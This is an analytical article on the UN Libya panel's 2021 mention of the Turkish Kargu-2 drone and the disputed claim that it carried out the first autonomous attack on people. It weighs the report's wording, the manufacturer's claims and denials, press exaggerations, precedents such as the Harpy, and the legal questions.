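# The Kargu-2 in Libya and the claim of a first autonomous attack

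## What the UN panel reported about the Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021, a United Nations panel named it in an account of attacks on retreating fighters in Libya's civil war in 2020, and classed it among "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). This is the diplomatic term for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Within weeks, the press was asking whether a machine had attacked people on its own for the first time. The debate is based on a few sentences in the panel's 548-page report on breaches of an arms embargo.

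### The siege of Tripoli and the embargo

In 2019 the Government of National Accord (GNA), which the UN recognised and Turkey backed, held Libya's capital, Tripoli. It was fighting for control of the country against armed groups under Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. Haftar's forces had weapons from the United Arab Emirates and, later, Russian fighters and aircraft. They attacked Tripoli on 4 April 2019 and besieged it until early June 2020.

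Haftar's forces had the advantage in the air for most of that time. Jason Pack and Wolfgang Pusztai, in a November 2020 analysis for the Middle East Institute, attributed this mainly to technology from the Emirates and others, old Soviet-built aircraft and skilled personnel. Turkey had been sending the GNA some help since May 2019, including the Bayraktar TB2, an armed drone larger than the Kargu-2 that a crew flies remotely and that returns to base after firing. Binnie (2019) reported that Haftar's side had destroyed many of the TB2s by December. Turkey and the GNA signed an agreement on security and military cooperation on 27 November 2019, and from January 2020 Turkey sent weapons and planners on a scale that Pack and Pusztai believe decided the battle for Tripoli.

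Foreign arms deliveries to both sides broke an embargo that the UN Security Council had imposed in 2011. The embargo covers weapons, ammunition, military vehicles, spare parts and mercenaries entering or leaving Libya. A six-member Panel of Experts (the Panel) investigates breaches of this and other sanctions and reports to the Council. *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (Majumdar Roy Choudhury, Aoun and colleagues, 2021) covered October 2019 to January 2021 and found the embargo "totally ineffective". UN News quoted that phrase in its headline, *Libya arms embargo 'totally ineffective'* (2021), which did not mention drones. The Panel complained that Turkey, Jordan and the Emirates had either left its questions about arms supplies unanswered or replied without detail.

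The Panel discussed the Kargu-2 in its chapter on the embargo, under the heading "Impact on conflict dynamics", to illustrate how the illegal deliveries had affected the course of the war. How much any one weapon did by itself was a side issue. The Panel never defined LAWS, and its list of abbreviations only spells out the term.

### The drone, and four ways to use it

The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter, or four-rotor drone. It is also a loitering munition, a small expendable aircraft that waits over an area and destroys its target by crashing into it with a warhead. According to STM's current product page, *KARGU*, it weighs 7.7 kg with its payload and flies for 30 minutes. The operator can be up to 10 km away with an external antenna, or 6.5 km with the antenna on the control unit. It cruises at 72 km/h and dives at about twice that speed. The anti-personnel warhead weighs 1.4 kg and throws out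 840 metal fragments; an alternative warhead pierces armour. One soldier can operate the system, call off an attack and bring the drone back.

These are today's figures. When STM first showed the Kargu-2 in 2017, it had a range of 5 km and an endurance of ten minutes, according to Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017). The drones in Libya may have performed somewhere between the 2017 figures and today's.

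"Autonomous" can mean several things in a Kargu-2 attack. If a soldier launches the drone towards a road a few kilometres away, where a beaten unit is retreating in trucks, the attack could run in any of four modes.

In *manual steering*, the soldier watches the drone's camera picture, chooses a target such as a truck, and flies the drone into it. The picture and the soldier's commands travel over a radio connection called the data link, which has to hold until impact. An enemy can spoil the attack at any moment before then by jamming the link, or blocking its radio signals.

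In *terminal guidance*, the soldier still chooses the truck and marks it on the screen, but the drone flies the last stretch itself. Its software tracks the marked shape from one camera image to the next and steers towards it. The drone needs its link to the soldier only until the truck is marked, so jamming that begins during the dive comes too late to save the truck, even though the software had no part in choosing it.

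In *search with approval*, the software does more. As the drone flies over the road, the software classifies objects in the camera's view as cars, trucks or people. When it detects a likely military truck, it displays the truck on the soldier's screen with a request to confirm the target. The drone attacks only if the soldier confirms, so the link must work until then.

In *autonomous target selection*, the soldier enters an area and a type of target before launch, and the drone attacks whatever the software matches to that type. If the soldier enters a stretch of road and trucks as the target, which truck the drone hits, and when, depends on the software and on which trucks drive past. The drone needs no data link after launch, and nobody is watching its video to notice if the software has picked a farmer's truck.

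Only autonomous target selection fits the International Committee of the Red Cross's working definition of an autonomous weapon. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the organisation's August 2021 statement, which describes weapons triggered by their environment on the basis of a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The user chooses neither the specific target nor the precise time and place of the strike. A lost radio link is a poor test of whether a drone selected its own target, because a drone under terminal guidance can also strike without a link.

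STM's sales material from those years does not establish which modes the Kargu-2 had. The text in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018) describes "both autonomous and manual modes" for use against targets such as vehicles and persons. Its list of capabilities includes "Joint autonomous tracking, steering & hit", which could describe terminal guidance. It also includes detecting and classifying objects, which both search with approval and autonomous target selection would require. The list does not specify whether a person has to approve the target. sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020) carried much the same description in November 2020, after the fighting around Tripoli. STM's current page, however, states that navigation can be fully autonomous, while the strike is "fully performed by the operator".

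### Paragraphs 60 to 65

Majumdar Roy Choudhury and colleagues describe the campaign in six paragraphs, starting in paragraph 60 with a stalemate at the end of 2019. Haftar's forces controlled the roads into Tripoli. Their fighter aircraft, attack helicopters and Chinese-made Wing Loong II drones gave them local air superiority over most of the country. GNA forces held Tripoli and Misrata but could attack from the air only with the TB2. It was vulnerable on the ground at the two cities' airports and an easy target in flight for the Pantsir S-1, a mobile air defence system that the Emirates had supplied to Haftar.

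According to paragraph 61, Turkey responded soon after the agreement of 27 November. It stationed frigates off the western coast as a medium-range air defence "umbrella", put Hawk anti-aircraft missiles at the airports of Tripoli and Misrata, and added Korkut anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-fired missiles for closer range. According to paragraph 62, this cancelled Haftar's advantage in the air early in 2020, and Turkey could then bring in equipment through ports and airports without interference. Turkish military advisers also reorganised the planning of GNA forces, who began to react faster than Haftar's forces, which had to clear every military decision with the top of their command.

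The panel describes the offensive in paragraph 63, before any mention of the Kargu-2. On 27 March 2020 the GNA's prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced Operation Peace Storm along the coast. The frigates and Korkut guns protected the advancing troops from air attack. Turkish-operated signals intelligence and surveillance drones located the enemy. Self-propelled howitzers and rocket launchers then fired long-range precision munitions at tanks and heavy guns of mid-twentieth-century design.

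The Panel then wrote that supply convoys and retreating units of Haftar's forces were "subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged". It attributed these attacks to unmanned combat aerial vehicles "or" to LAWS such as the Kargu-2 and "other loitering munitions". Unmanned combat aerial vehicles are ordinary armed drones like the TB2, with a crew at the controls. Because the Panel wrote "or", the sentence would be true even if TB2s had carried out nearly all the attacks. It also doesn't link the Kargu-2 to an attack on any particular convoy or group of fighters. The word "other" makes the Kargu-2 a loitering munition as well as a LAWS, which leaves unclear whether the Panel thought the two terms meant the same thing. "Remotely" could imply an operator at the controls, but in the following paragraphs the Panel used "remote" for air attack in general.

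The claim of a first autonomous attack depends on the next sentence. The Panel wrote that the LAWS were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". A "fire and forget" missile needs no guidance after launch, but the shooter has normally chosen the target beforehand. Adding "find" implies that the weapon finds its target after launch, which is a fair description of autonomous target selection. The remark about connectivity, taken by itself, would also fit a drone that completes its dive after an operator has marked a truck. On either reading, the sentence describes how the weapons were programmed, and the Panel did not add that any of them found and struck a target in this way.

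At the end of paragraph 63, the Panel reported that the GNA's side used a Turkish jamming system called Koral to neutralise the drones of Haftar's forces. The Panel did not mention Haftar's forces jamming a Kargu-2 in the six paragraphs, but elsewhere in the report it listed an anti-drone gun, first identified in March 2020, among the equipment that had reached those forces.

In paragraph 64 the Panel wrote that Haftar's units had neither the training nor the motivation to defend themselves against the new technology and usually "retreated in disarray". While retreating, they suffered "continual harassment from the unmanned combat aerial vehicles and lethal autonomous weapons systems". The "and" here makes it more likely that the Panel believed LAWS had taken part, but the sentence is still a general statement about a campaign of several months.

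In the same paragraph, the Panel went on to say that the two kinds of weapon together were proving highly effective against the Pantsir S-1 missile systems. The next sentence begins "These suffered significant casualties". "These" refers to the Pantsirs, since it directly follows the mention of them and the sentence goes on to describe their use of cameras instead of radar to escape jamming. The casualties are therefore air defence vehicles, perhaps with their crews. James Vincent of *The Verge*, in an article that Rešlová reprints, misread the sentence as being about Haftar's forces. The Panel did not say that the Kargu-2 had killed or wounded any fighters.

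In paragraph 65, the Panel described Turkey's "advanced military technology" as a decisive element in Haftar's defeat in western Libya. It cited "remote air technology" combined with good intelligence, but did not name the Kargu-2 or LAWS. The Panel added that MiG-29 and Su-24 jets, which arrived in May 2020, and Pantsirs controlled by Russian private military companies had produced a new stand-off.

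### The transfer record and the missing details

The Kargu-2 appears again a few pages later, in a table of arms transfers to GNA forces. The entry gives 27 May 2020 as the "date identified", Turkey as the responsible state and "STM Kargu-2 loitering munition" as the equipment. The remarks column is empty, though the Panel noted "satellite imagery" there for the Hawk missiles and "confidential sources" for the Koral jammer. The entry also refers to annex 30, a one-page "Infographic for STM Kargu-2 loitering munition". The Panel used such infographics to set out the details and evidence of major embargo violations. It called the drone a loitering munition in both the table and the annex, and used the label LAWS only in its account of the fighting.

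The date in the table is when the Panel identified the transfer, not when an attack took place. This was two months into the offensive and shortly before Haftar's forces left the outskirts of Tripoli, and the drones could have arrived well before then. Vincent placed the episode in March 2020, but that is when the offensive began, and the word "subsequently" in paragraph 63 means the episode could have happened at any later point in the retreat.

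Loitering munitions other than the Kargu-2 were also in the area. The Panel identified an Israeli-designed Harpy on 6 April and, on 14 April, a Warmate whose supplier and user it could not name. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Losses Impact Turkey’s Fighting in Libya* lists loitering munitions among both sides' weapons that month. A crashed or exploded drone on a Libyan road in the spring of 2020 would therefore not by itself have identified STM as the manufacturer.

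The six paragraphs and the table give no date, place, unit under attack or number of dead and wounded for a Kargu-2 strike. The Panel did not say whether Libyans or Turks launched the drones, or which of the four modes the drones were in when they struck.

The Panel did not try to reconstruct any Kargu-2 attack in the detail it gave to attacks it specifically investigated. For the air strike on the Tripoli military academy, the report gives the date (4 January 2020), a death toll of 30 and a finding on the laws of war. An annex includes a Libyan defence ministry report that identifies the missile from its fragments. For the explosions that killed 17 civilians at Qasr Bin Ghashir on 3 June, the Panel gave the approximate hour and said its images were too poor to identify the weapon.

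## The case that Libya saw the first autonomous attack on people

The Panel's report came out in March 2021, but hardly anyone remarked on the Kargu-2 for more than two months. Steve Trimble's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* dates the change to late May, when Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drones and weapons of mass destruction, wrote about the passage in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, under the headline "Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly". The same month, David Hambling, a journalist who had covered the Kargu for *Forbes* a year earlier, reported the story in *New Scientist* as "Drones may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time". Hambling cautioned that the details had not been released and that it was unclear whether there were any casualties, but thought it might already be too late to ban such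 weapons before anyone used them.

Larger outlets followed within days. Axios published *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) on 29 May. Connecticut Public, an NPR member station, carried NPR's 1 June story as *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021), and The World interviewed Kallenborn on 2 June in *Killer robots in the sky* (2021). The New York Times published *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) on 3 June. The newspaper asked the UN and STM for comment. The UN declined to discuss the report, and STM did not respond.

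### Kallenborn's argument

Kallenborn relied partly on the Panel's wording and partly on the drone's capabilities. The Panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapons system. That label is some evidence for the claim, because the investigators could have used the plainer term "loitering munition", as they did in their table of arms transfers.

The Panel also wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator. Terminal guidance could still fit that description, so much depends on the word "find" in the Panel's phrase "fire, forget and find". If the Panel chose the word with care, the drone itself searched for its target. NPR explained the phrase as a weapon that can guide itself to its target once fired, but this would also describe an ordinary homing missile and makes "find" redundant.

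Kallenborn wrote that the Kargu could use "machine learning-based object classification to select and engage targets". Such software learns from example images to sort objects in a camera's view into types, such as cars and people. He also described an STM video in which a Kargu dives steeply at a target among a group of manikins. In sales text that James Vincent quoted in The Verge's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?*, STM mentioned "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" and gave "vehicle, person etc." as examples of targets. With the software on board, the drone would not need a radio link to tell a person from a car.

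Kallenborn wrote that if "anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the "first known case of artificial intelligence-based autonomous weapons being used to kill". The claim covers only weapons that kill a target after recognising it with AI. Some older weapons also attack without a person approving each target, for example by homing on radar signals.

He believed the Panel "heavily implies" that people had died, though he added that it was not explicit. His reason was that LAWS had contributed to losses among the Pantsir S-1 air defence vehicles, which have crews. The implication is weaker than he believed, because the Panel attributed those losses to ordinary armed drones and LAWS in combination. Remotely piloted TB2s could therefore have killed any crew members who died.

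Kallenborn was even more careful in interviews. He told the *Times* that the drone had clearly been used in the conflict, but that it was unclear whether anyone had let it select a target or whether it had harmed anyone while doing so. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), he said "we know the weapon can" attack people autonomously, and that the only real question was whether one operator had decided to use it that way. This is probably the most persuasive version of the case, because it requires only that one soldier, at some point in a campaign of several months, chose a function the drone already had, without any special order from Ankara or Tripoli.

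The Panel had some evidence for the attacks. According to Trimble, it cited a single confidential source, in a footnote, for the claim that the drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's forces. This is stronger evidence than an inference from a brochure, but the citation does not establish whether the source had watched a strike, knew how the operators had set the drones, or knew only which model was in use.

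### What STM advertised

Kallenborn's claim that "we know the weapon can" depends heavily on the manufacturer's publicity. STM's sales text already listed people among the Kargu's targets in 2018. On 12 September 2019, six months before the GNA's offensive, Daily Sabah's *Domestically-developed kamikaze drones to join Turkish army’s inventory as of 2020* (2019) reported what STM's then chief executive, Murat Ikinci, had told the newspaper *Hürriyet*. He said that all the drones in a squadron had artificial intelligence and facial recognition, and that if the enemy hit one, another could take over its preset mission.

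Facial recognition would go well beyond telling people from trucks, because it identifies a particular person. But the article is not much of a technical document. It says 30 of these small drones could destroy "an entire brigade and warship", and Ikinci gave their range as 15 km, 50% more than STM advertises today. He also did not say whether the software could start an attack on a face it recognised, or only show the match to an operator.

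The remark circulated again in June 2020, as the siege of Tripoli was ending. Turkish Minute, summarising Hambling's *Forbes* article, reported that facial recognition suggested the Kargu could seek out specific individuals. The same summary described a less dramatic "standard mode", in which an operator controls the drone directly and the drone uses terminal guidance to lock on to a target once one has been spotted.

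The War Zone's *Turkey Now Has Swarming Suicide Drones It Could Export*, from the same month, describes something much closer to autonomous target selection. In a "semi-autonomous mode", the operator sends the drone to an area, where it can "detect and engage targets on its own". The operator can redirect the drone or abort its attack while the radio link holds. The War Zone did not specify whether the drone would break off if it lost the link. If it carried on, nobody could stop it. The article treated a "fully-autonomous mode" for groups of Kargus as a future possibility.

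STM made more modest claims that month in *AA Tours State of the Art Turkish UAV Maker* (2020), a press release dated 20 June. It credited the Kargu with "advanced machine vision capabilities" and reported more than 500 on order. The company had begun exercises with swarms of up to 20 drones the year before, but expected to need another 12 to 18 months to offer full swarming to the Turkish military. It named the Turkish armed forces and gendarmerie as the drone's users so far and did not mention Libya.

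These statements make it plausible that a Kargu-2 in Libya could classify people and vehicles. They are weaker evidence that it could attack them without approval, and the most specific description of such a mode came after most of the fighting around Tripoli.

### Mistaken targets and the problem of proof

Kallenborn distinguished AI-based weapons from older ones because the two make different mistakes. He told The Verge that loitering munitions typically respond to radar emissions, and a child walking down the street isn't carrying a high-powered radar. Software that classifies camera images might mistake that child for a soldier. He called current systems "highly brittle" and cited a study in which changing a single pixel led machine vision to a radically different conclusion about an image. He gave the *Times* the example of a farmer whose rake looks like a gun. He said it was an open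 question how often such errors would occur in real use.

He expected swarms to make the problem worse. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* quotes him warning of "cascading error", in which one drone shares its mistake with the others.

In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, described the Kargu-2 as an anti-personnel weapon that can select human targets, unlike the TB2 or the Harpy, an Israeli munition that homes in on radar. Using it against a retreating force raises a particular legal problem. The law of armed conflict protects fighters who are surrendering or too badly hurt to defend themselves, and image software may fail to recognise that someone is unconscious or has internal injuries. Fighters who drop their weapons might be easier to detect, but some cannot drop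 them.

In Nasu's view, a commander could comply with the law without a person approving every strike, by restricting the drone to places where no civilians were expected, provided the software could also spare people who were out of the fight. He thought the argument over whether a robot had killed someone distracted from whether people had used it lawfully.

That argument is hard to settle because, as Kallenborn also noted, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." A witness on the road would see a quadcopter dive and explode in either case. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) argued that this is a general problem for arms control, because autonomy may be just a software setting on a weapon that also accepts remote control. He proposed that investigators examine weapons after use, including flight logs, stored images, video and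 hardware. They could also use intercepted orders.

Some of these methods would help little with a Kargu-2. Kallenborn would regard a drone that seemed unable to receive commands as strong evidence of autonomous use, but the Kargu-2 is built to receive them. A chip designed for AI would show at most what the drone could do, since the same chip can support terminal guidance. According to The Observer's *Was artificial intelligence drone deployed to kill in Libya*, someone later recovered remnants of a Kargu-2. Fragments could confirm the model, but an investigator would need surviving data or an operator's testimony to learn how the drone chose its target. An autonomous attack could therefore have gone unnoticed, though the difficulty of proving one doesn't make it more likely to have happened.

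### How the story grew

Many retellings dropped Kallenborn's conditions. George Mason University, where he was a policy fellow, began its article by saying that a drone had "autonomously attacked soldiers", although he said later in the article that nobody knew this. Axios also began by stating an attack as fact, then added "if confirmed" in the next sentence. The Axios headline included the word "may", but World Politics Review's *The Campaign to Ban ‘Killer Robots’ Just Got a Boost* omitted it, citing the headline as "The Age of Killer Robots Has Already Begun".

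A small change to a quotation was more misleading. CNET's story, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, quotes the Panel's sentence about the hunt for retreating forces but omits the unmanned combat aerial vehicles and the word "or". The Panel had given two kinds of drone as alternatives, but the shortened sentence means that LAWS carried out the attacks. NPR and the *Times* quoted both alternatives.

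Accounts of the attack also became more specific about its date. NPR wrote of a "March 2020 skirmish", and CNET and The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* also placed the attack in that month. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) gives an exact day, opening with the drones hunting people in Tripoli on 27 March 2020. The Panel gave that date for the announcement of the offensive, not for any drone attack.

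Claims of deaths arose in two ways. Vincent misread "significant casualties", a phrase that Kallenborn and Trimble had both correctly applied to the Pantsirs. Other writers simply reported a killing. Lionel (2021), in *World in shock as “killer drone” hunts and kill on its own*, wrote on 31 May that the drone had hunted down and killed a human target, and attributed the story to the Panel. NPR, by contrast, reported that the Panel had not explicitly said the weapons killed anyone.

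Other details have no basis in the Panel's account of the campaign. The Daily Star put "autonomous mode" in quotation marks as if the Panel had used the phrase. The Observer attributed "swarm attacks" to the Panel. Such attacks are also technically doubtful, because STM did not expect to deliver full swarming until mid-2021 at the earliest.

Kallenborn's conditional claim still holds after all of these corrections, because it never depended on a date in March, a swarm or a confirmed death. His argument from the Panel's wording also holds, though it shows at most how the weapons were programmed. His suggestion that the attacks probably killed someone is weaker. Even if a Kargu-2 had found and destroyed a Pantsir by itself, it would have attacked an air defence vehicle, the kind of target that the Harpy was built to attack. The convoys and retreating units are better candidates for an autonomous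 attack on people, but the Panel mentioned no casualties among them.

*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), called the drones "probably not quite killer robots, but also not quite dumb weapons". It said they could probably tell people from cars in a video but could not set priorities among objectives or make legal judgements. A drone could meet the Red Cross's definition with far cruder judgement than this standard requires.

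*New Scientist* has since reported another "first", in Ukraine, under the headline "Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time" (quoted in Small Wars Journal, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told the magazine that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 in a fully autonomous mode. Human-piloted drones then inspected the area, and the reported toll was "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kokhanovskyy works in the industry that built the weapons, but his account both specifies the mode and reports deaths. The Panel did not do this for any Kargu-2 strike in Libya.

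## The case that autonomy was not shown, or was not new

### The Turkish denials

In June 2021 STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied the story in an interview with *Nikkei Asia*. According to The EurAsian Times, he said that an attack needs "a manual operator pressing a button", and that the operator can cancel it at any time before the drone strikes. He said the drone used autonomous technology only to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a study of 24 such weapons, quotes him as saying more categorically in the interview that without the button press "it is not possible for the drone to select a target and attack". Güleryüz was describing a drone that can search for targets but needs an operator's approval to attack.

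TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes İsmail Demir, Turkey's defence procurement chief, as saying that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field". But he said that Turkish forces never attack a target they have not identified with complete certainty, and that they have a clear procedure for giving the final order.

These two accounts are hard to reconcile. Güleryüz said the drone could not attack by itself, while Demir said that Turkey could field such a capability but chose not to use it. Demir also said that people controlled the drone's navigation, one of the two tasks Güleryüz had assigned to the software. Loose translation may explain some of these differences. A bigger weakness is that Demir vouched only for the Turkish armed forces, and the Panel did not say whether Turks or Libyans launched the drones.

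Both men had reasons to deny the story whether or not it was true. The Panel had just found Turkey in breach of the arms embargo, and Güleryüz was hoping to export the drone, especially to Asia. But STM's older advertising is biased the other way, because a company benefits from making a new drone sound intelligent. UNIDIR judged that contractors' claims about artificial intelligence are often about as credible as a malign actor's assurances that a human is in control.

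Bode and Watts compared STM's wording before and after the Panel's report. In 2018 the company called the Kargu-2 an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone". It later dropped "autonomous" from that description, and in July 2021 it said the drone's autonomy was for "navigational purposes only". Bode and Watts concluded that STM had probably changed its language but not the drone. The timing makes this plausible but does not establish which description was accurate.

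They also thought that the denials explicitly contradicted the earlier marketing, but the contradiction may be smaller than that. STM's 2018 promotional video, which they quote, advertised an ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". An operator who types in coordinates has already chosen what to hit, and the drone only has to fly there. STM was therefore using "autonomous" for attacks in which a person selects the target. Güleryüz's denial is harder to reconcile with The War Zone's June 2020 description of a mode in which the drone could "detect and engage targets on its own".

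Güleryüz's account later received some private support from an engineer who had worked on the Kargu. Federico Borsari, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, reported that the engineer told him in Istanbul in October 2023 that the system is not programmed to attack without human supervision. A private remark is less likely than a press statement to be advertising, but the engineer was also a former senior military officer and was speaking three years after the fighting. "Supervision" is a weaker word than "approval", since a soldier could supervise an attack by watching it on a screen.

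STM has since gone back to advertising autonomy. In 2025, it described a Kargu that homes in on radio signals as "fully autonomous". In May 2026, according to STM (2026), a single operator launched 20 Kargus with live warheads at a Turkish military exercise, and the drones detected and classified targets autonomously. Güleryüz praised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". STM had had six years since the siege of Tripoli to develop the drone, so the exercise is poor evidence of what it could do in 2020. But the exercise does make it harder to rely on Güleryüz's assurance in 2021 that STM always thought a human should be involved.

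The denials are therefore weak evidence, but STM did not have to prove that no drone chose its own targets in Libya. The claim that one did needs its own evidence, most of which has to come from the Panel.

### What the Panel had to go on

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (Majumdar Roy Choudhury and colleagues) attached one general footnote to the heading of its account of the fighting. The footnote lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two policy papers, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. One paper came from the PRIO Cyprus Centre, and the other was Pack and Pusztai's *Turning the Tide* (2020), a Middle East Institute analysis of how Turkey won the battle for Tripoli. The sentences about lethal autonomous weapons systems have no separate footnote, so readers cannot tell which of these sources the Panel relied on for them.

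Trimble's article made the evidence for the attacks seem stronger by reporting that the Panel had cited a confidential source for them. He seems to have misread the placement of a footnote. The footnote, which reads "Confidential source", comes at the end of paragraph 63, after the sentence about Turkey's Koral jammer, and the Panel also cited confidential sources for the Koral in its table of arms transfers. A military source may still have told the Panel about the drones, but the Panel never linked a particular source to that claim.

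Olivier Dujardin, a French analyst, asked how any witness could have known that the drones were flying without a data link. In *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, published by Theatrum Belli, he pointed out that an observer would have needed to know which frequencies to listen to and have equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic. He thought the Panel had probably extrapolated from STM's publicity.

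This is a strong objection to testimony from people on the road, but it does not apply to the operators or their Turkish advisers, who would have known how they had set the drones. The Panel's "confidential military sources" could have included such people. However, the Panel had little reason to press them about the drones' settings, because delivering a Kargu-2 broke the embargo whichever mode it flew in. As World Politics Review noted, the Panel mentioned the drone to criticise Turkey for sending weapons at all.

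Dujardin was less convincing when he argued that there was little point in flying the drone without a data link. Enemy jamming would be an obvious reason to do so, and Haftar's forces had received at least one type of anti-drone gun. He also suggested that the Panel might have slanted its account to pressure governments to regulate military AI, but he offered no evidence.

Other sceptics accepted that the drone might have been capable of autonomous attacks. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told The Verge, in an article Rešlová reprints, that the Kargu-2 was "open to being used in an autonomous way", but that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles had been used in the same battle, which made it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations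 told The New York Times that the Panel had not said how independently the drone acted, how much control people had over it, or what effect it had.

Kallenborn maintained that the Panel had heavily implied autonomous use, and said the first autonomous attack would not be announced in a press release. That may explain the missing evidence, but it does not resolve McDonald's doubt about Libya.

The Panel's wording doesn't resolve the question either, because weapons "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" could be drones in terminal guidance, which merely lock on to a target and track it. Dujardin thought this was how the Kargu normally attacked, with the data link kept open only so the operator could call the drone off or make it destroy itself. UNIDIR compared such drones to heat-seeking missiles, which it did not consider truly autonomous.

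An attack on coordinates typed in by an operator would also fit the sentence, and perhaps fits the word "programmed" better. It would work against a parked vehicle but not a moving convoy, which would have left by the time the drone arrived. Manual steering and search with approval fit the sentence badly, since both need a link at least until a person has decided to attack.

The main evidence for autonomous target selection is the word "find". But the Panel put the whole phrase "fire, forget and find" in quotation marks and introduced it with "in effect", so it may have been using a slogan loosely. The French version of the report, which Dujardin quotes, has no equivalent of "find" and describes the weapons as being in a mode "d'autoguidage automatique", or automatic homing. The Panel's original was in English, so the French wording suggests only that a translator understood the phrase as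 homing, which is closer to terminal guidance than to autonomous target selection.

Wreckage of a Kargu-2 from Libya could have helped more to disprove the claim than to prove it. Kallenborn wrote in Lawfare that the absence of a chip designed for AI would be strong evidence that a drone had no autonomous capabilities. Finding one would have settled little. The Panel identified at least one drone, apparently a Turkish Anka, from photographs of wreckage, with more than 80% confidence. Its table of arms transfers notes no such identification for the Kargu-2.

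### The Harpy and the meaning of "first"

Franke's second objection would apply even if the Panel had proved its case. She did not think Libya was a groundbreaking moment, telling the *Times* that loitering munitions had already appeared in several wars and that several manufacturers claimed theirs could act autonomously.

The usual example is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s to destroy air defences. Soldiers launch it from the ground towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It can stay there for up to nine hours, searching for radar signals, which matters because air defence crews often switch their radars off to avoid giving away their position. It dives at any source it detects, without a person approving the individual target. The manufacturer has called the Harpy "an autonomous weapon for all weather".

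A Harpy had appeared in the same war seven weeks before the date the Panel gave for the Kargu-2. The Panel listed it among the weapons transferred to GNA forces, but named no responsible state and recorded no confidence level in the table. The entry shows that the Panel identified the weapon in Libya, but not that anyone fired it at a target.

Given the Harpy's presence, the Panel may have had it partly in mind when it wrote "fire, forget and find", or may have applied a description of it to loitering munitions in general. The phrase describes a Harpy almost perfectly, and the Panel used it for "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in the plural, just after mentioning "other loitering munitions". But the Harpy cannot account for everything in the passage, because the Panel wrote that Pantsirs suffered losses even when their crews relied on cameras and kept their radars off, and a Harpy would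 then have had no signal to follow.

Whether Libya could have been the first autonomous attack depends on the definition. If an autonomous weapon is any weapon that selects its target after a person activates it, such attacks began decades earlier. The Verge noted that even a land mine attacks combatants without human oversight. In August 2021 the Red Cross described autonomous weapons as already in use, mostly against certain types of military objects. The Harpy is a less certain precedent than many writers assume, since Bode and Watts point out that it is still unclear whether anyone has fielded it in an autonomous mode.

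Borsari reserved full autonomy for weapons that keep learning and adjusting their choices. He classed the Harpy as predictable automation because its operator sets the search area and the range of radio frequencies in advance, and the weapon cannot change those rules. This stricter standard does not support the claim about Libya either, because Borsari knew of no evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous weapon in battle. STM advertised machine learning, but most likely meant software that had learned to recognise objects before the drone took off.

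The claim is stronger if "autonomous weapon" means one that recognises its targets through machine learning. This definition excludes the Harpy and the land mine, and leaves few candidates besides the Kargu-2. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the weapons they examined, the Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3. Kallenborn and Axios had this kind of "first" in mind, though both also specified that the weapon had killed. Libya remains a candidate only if somebody there used autonomous target selection, which the Panel did not establish.

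If the target must be a person, the event is more significant but the evidence for it is weaker. Anti-personnel mines already kill people without anyone approving the target, and the Panel's own list of ammunition transferred to Haftar's forces includes one type, the PMN-2. A machine that classified someone in a camera image as a target and then attacked would be new. The Red Cross considers such uses grave enough to recommend a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, though it would allow some that target objects under strict limits.

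To show that this happened in Libya, an investigator would need to know what type of target the operator had entered. A drone set to attack trucks could kill everyone inside one, but its target profile would still be a vehicle. Bode and Watts, citing an article on a US Army blog, write that GNA forces used a Kargu-2 against a Pantsir, which is also a vehicle. They do not say which mode the drone was in.

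### Whether "first" is the right question

In his Lieber Institute article, Nasu treated the lawfulness of the attacks as the question that mattered. Under the law of armed conflict, commanders and operators must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. Nobody can call off a drone that selects its own targets without a data link, so the lawfulness of its attack depends mainly on the limits the commander set beforehand and on what the software can recognise.

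This standard would have been difficult to meet in Libya. Software can learn to recognise uniforms, but members of armed groups may wear civilian clothes. Civilians who join the fighting lose their protection only while they are taking part, and a camera image may not show whether they have stopped. Nasu also argued that a commander who used the drone knowing that it could not spare people who were wounded or surrendering might in effect be ordering that there be no survivors, which the law prohibits as denying quarter.

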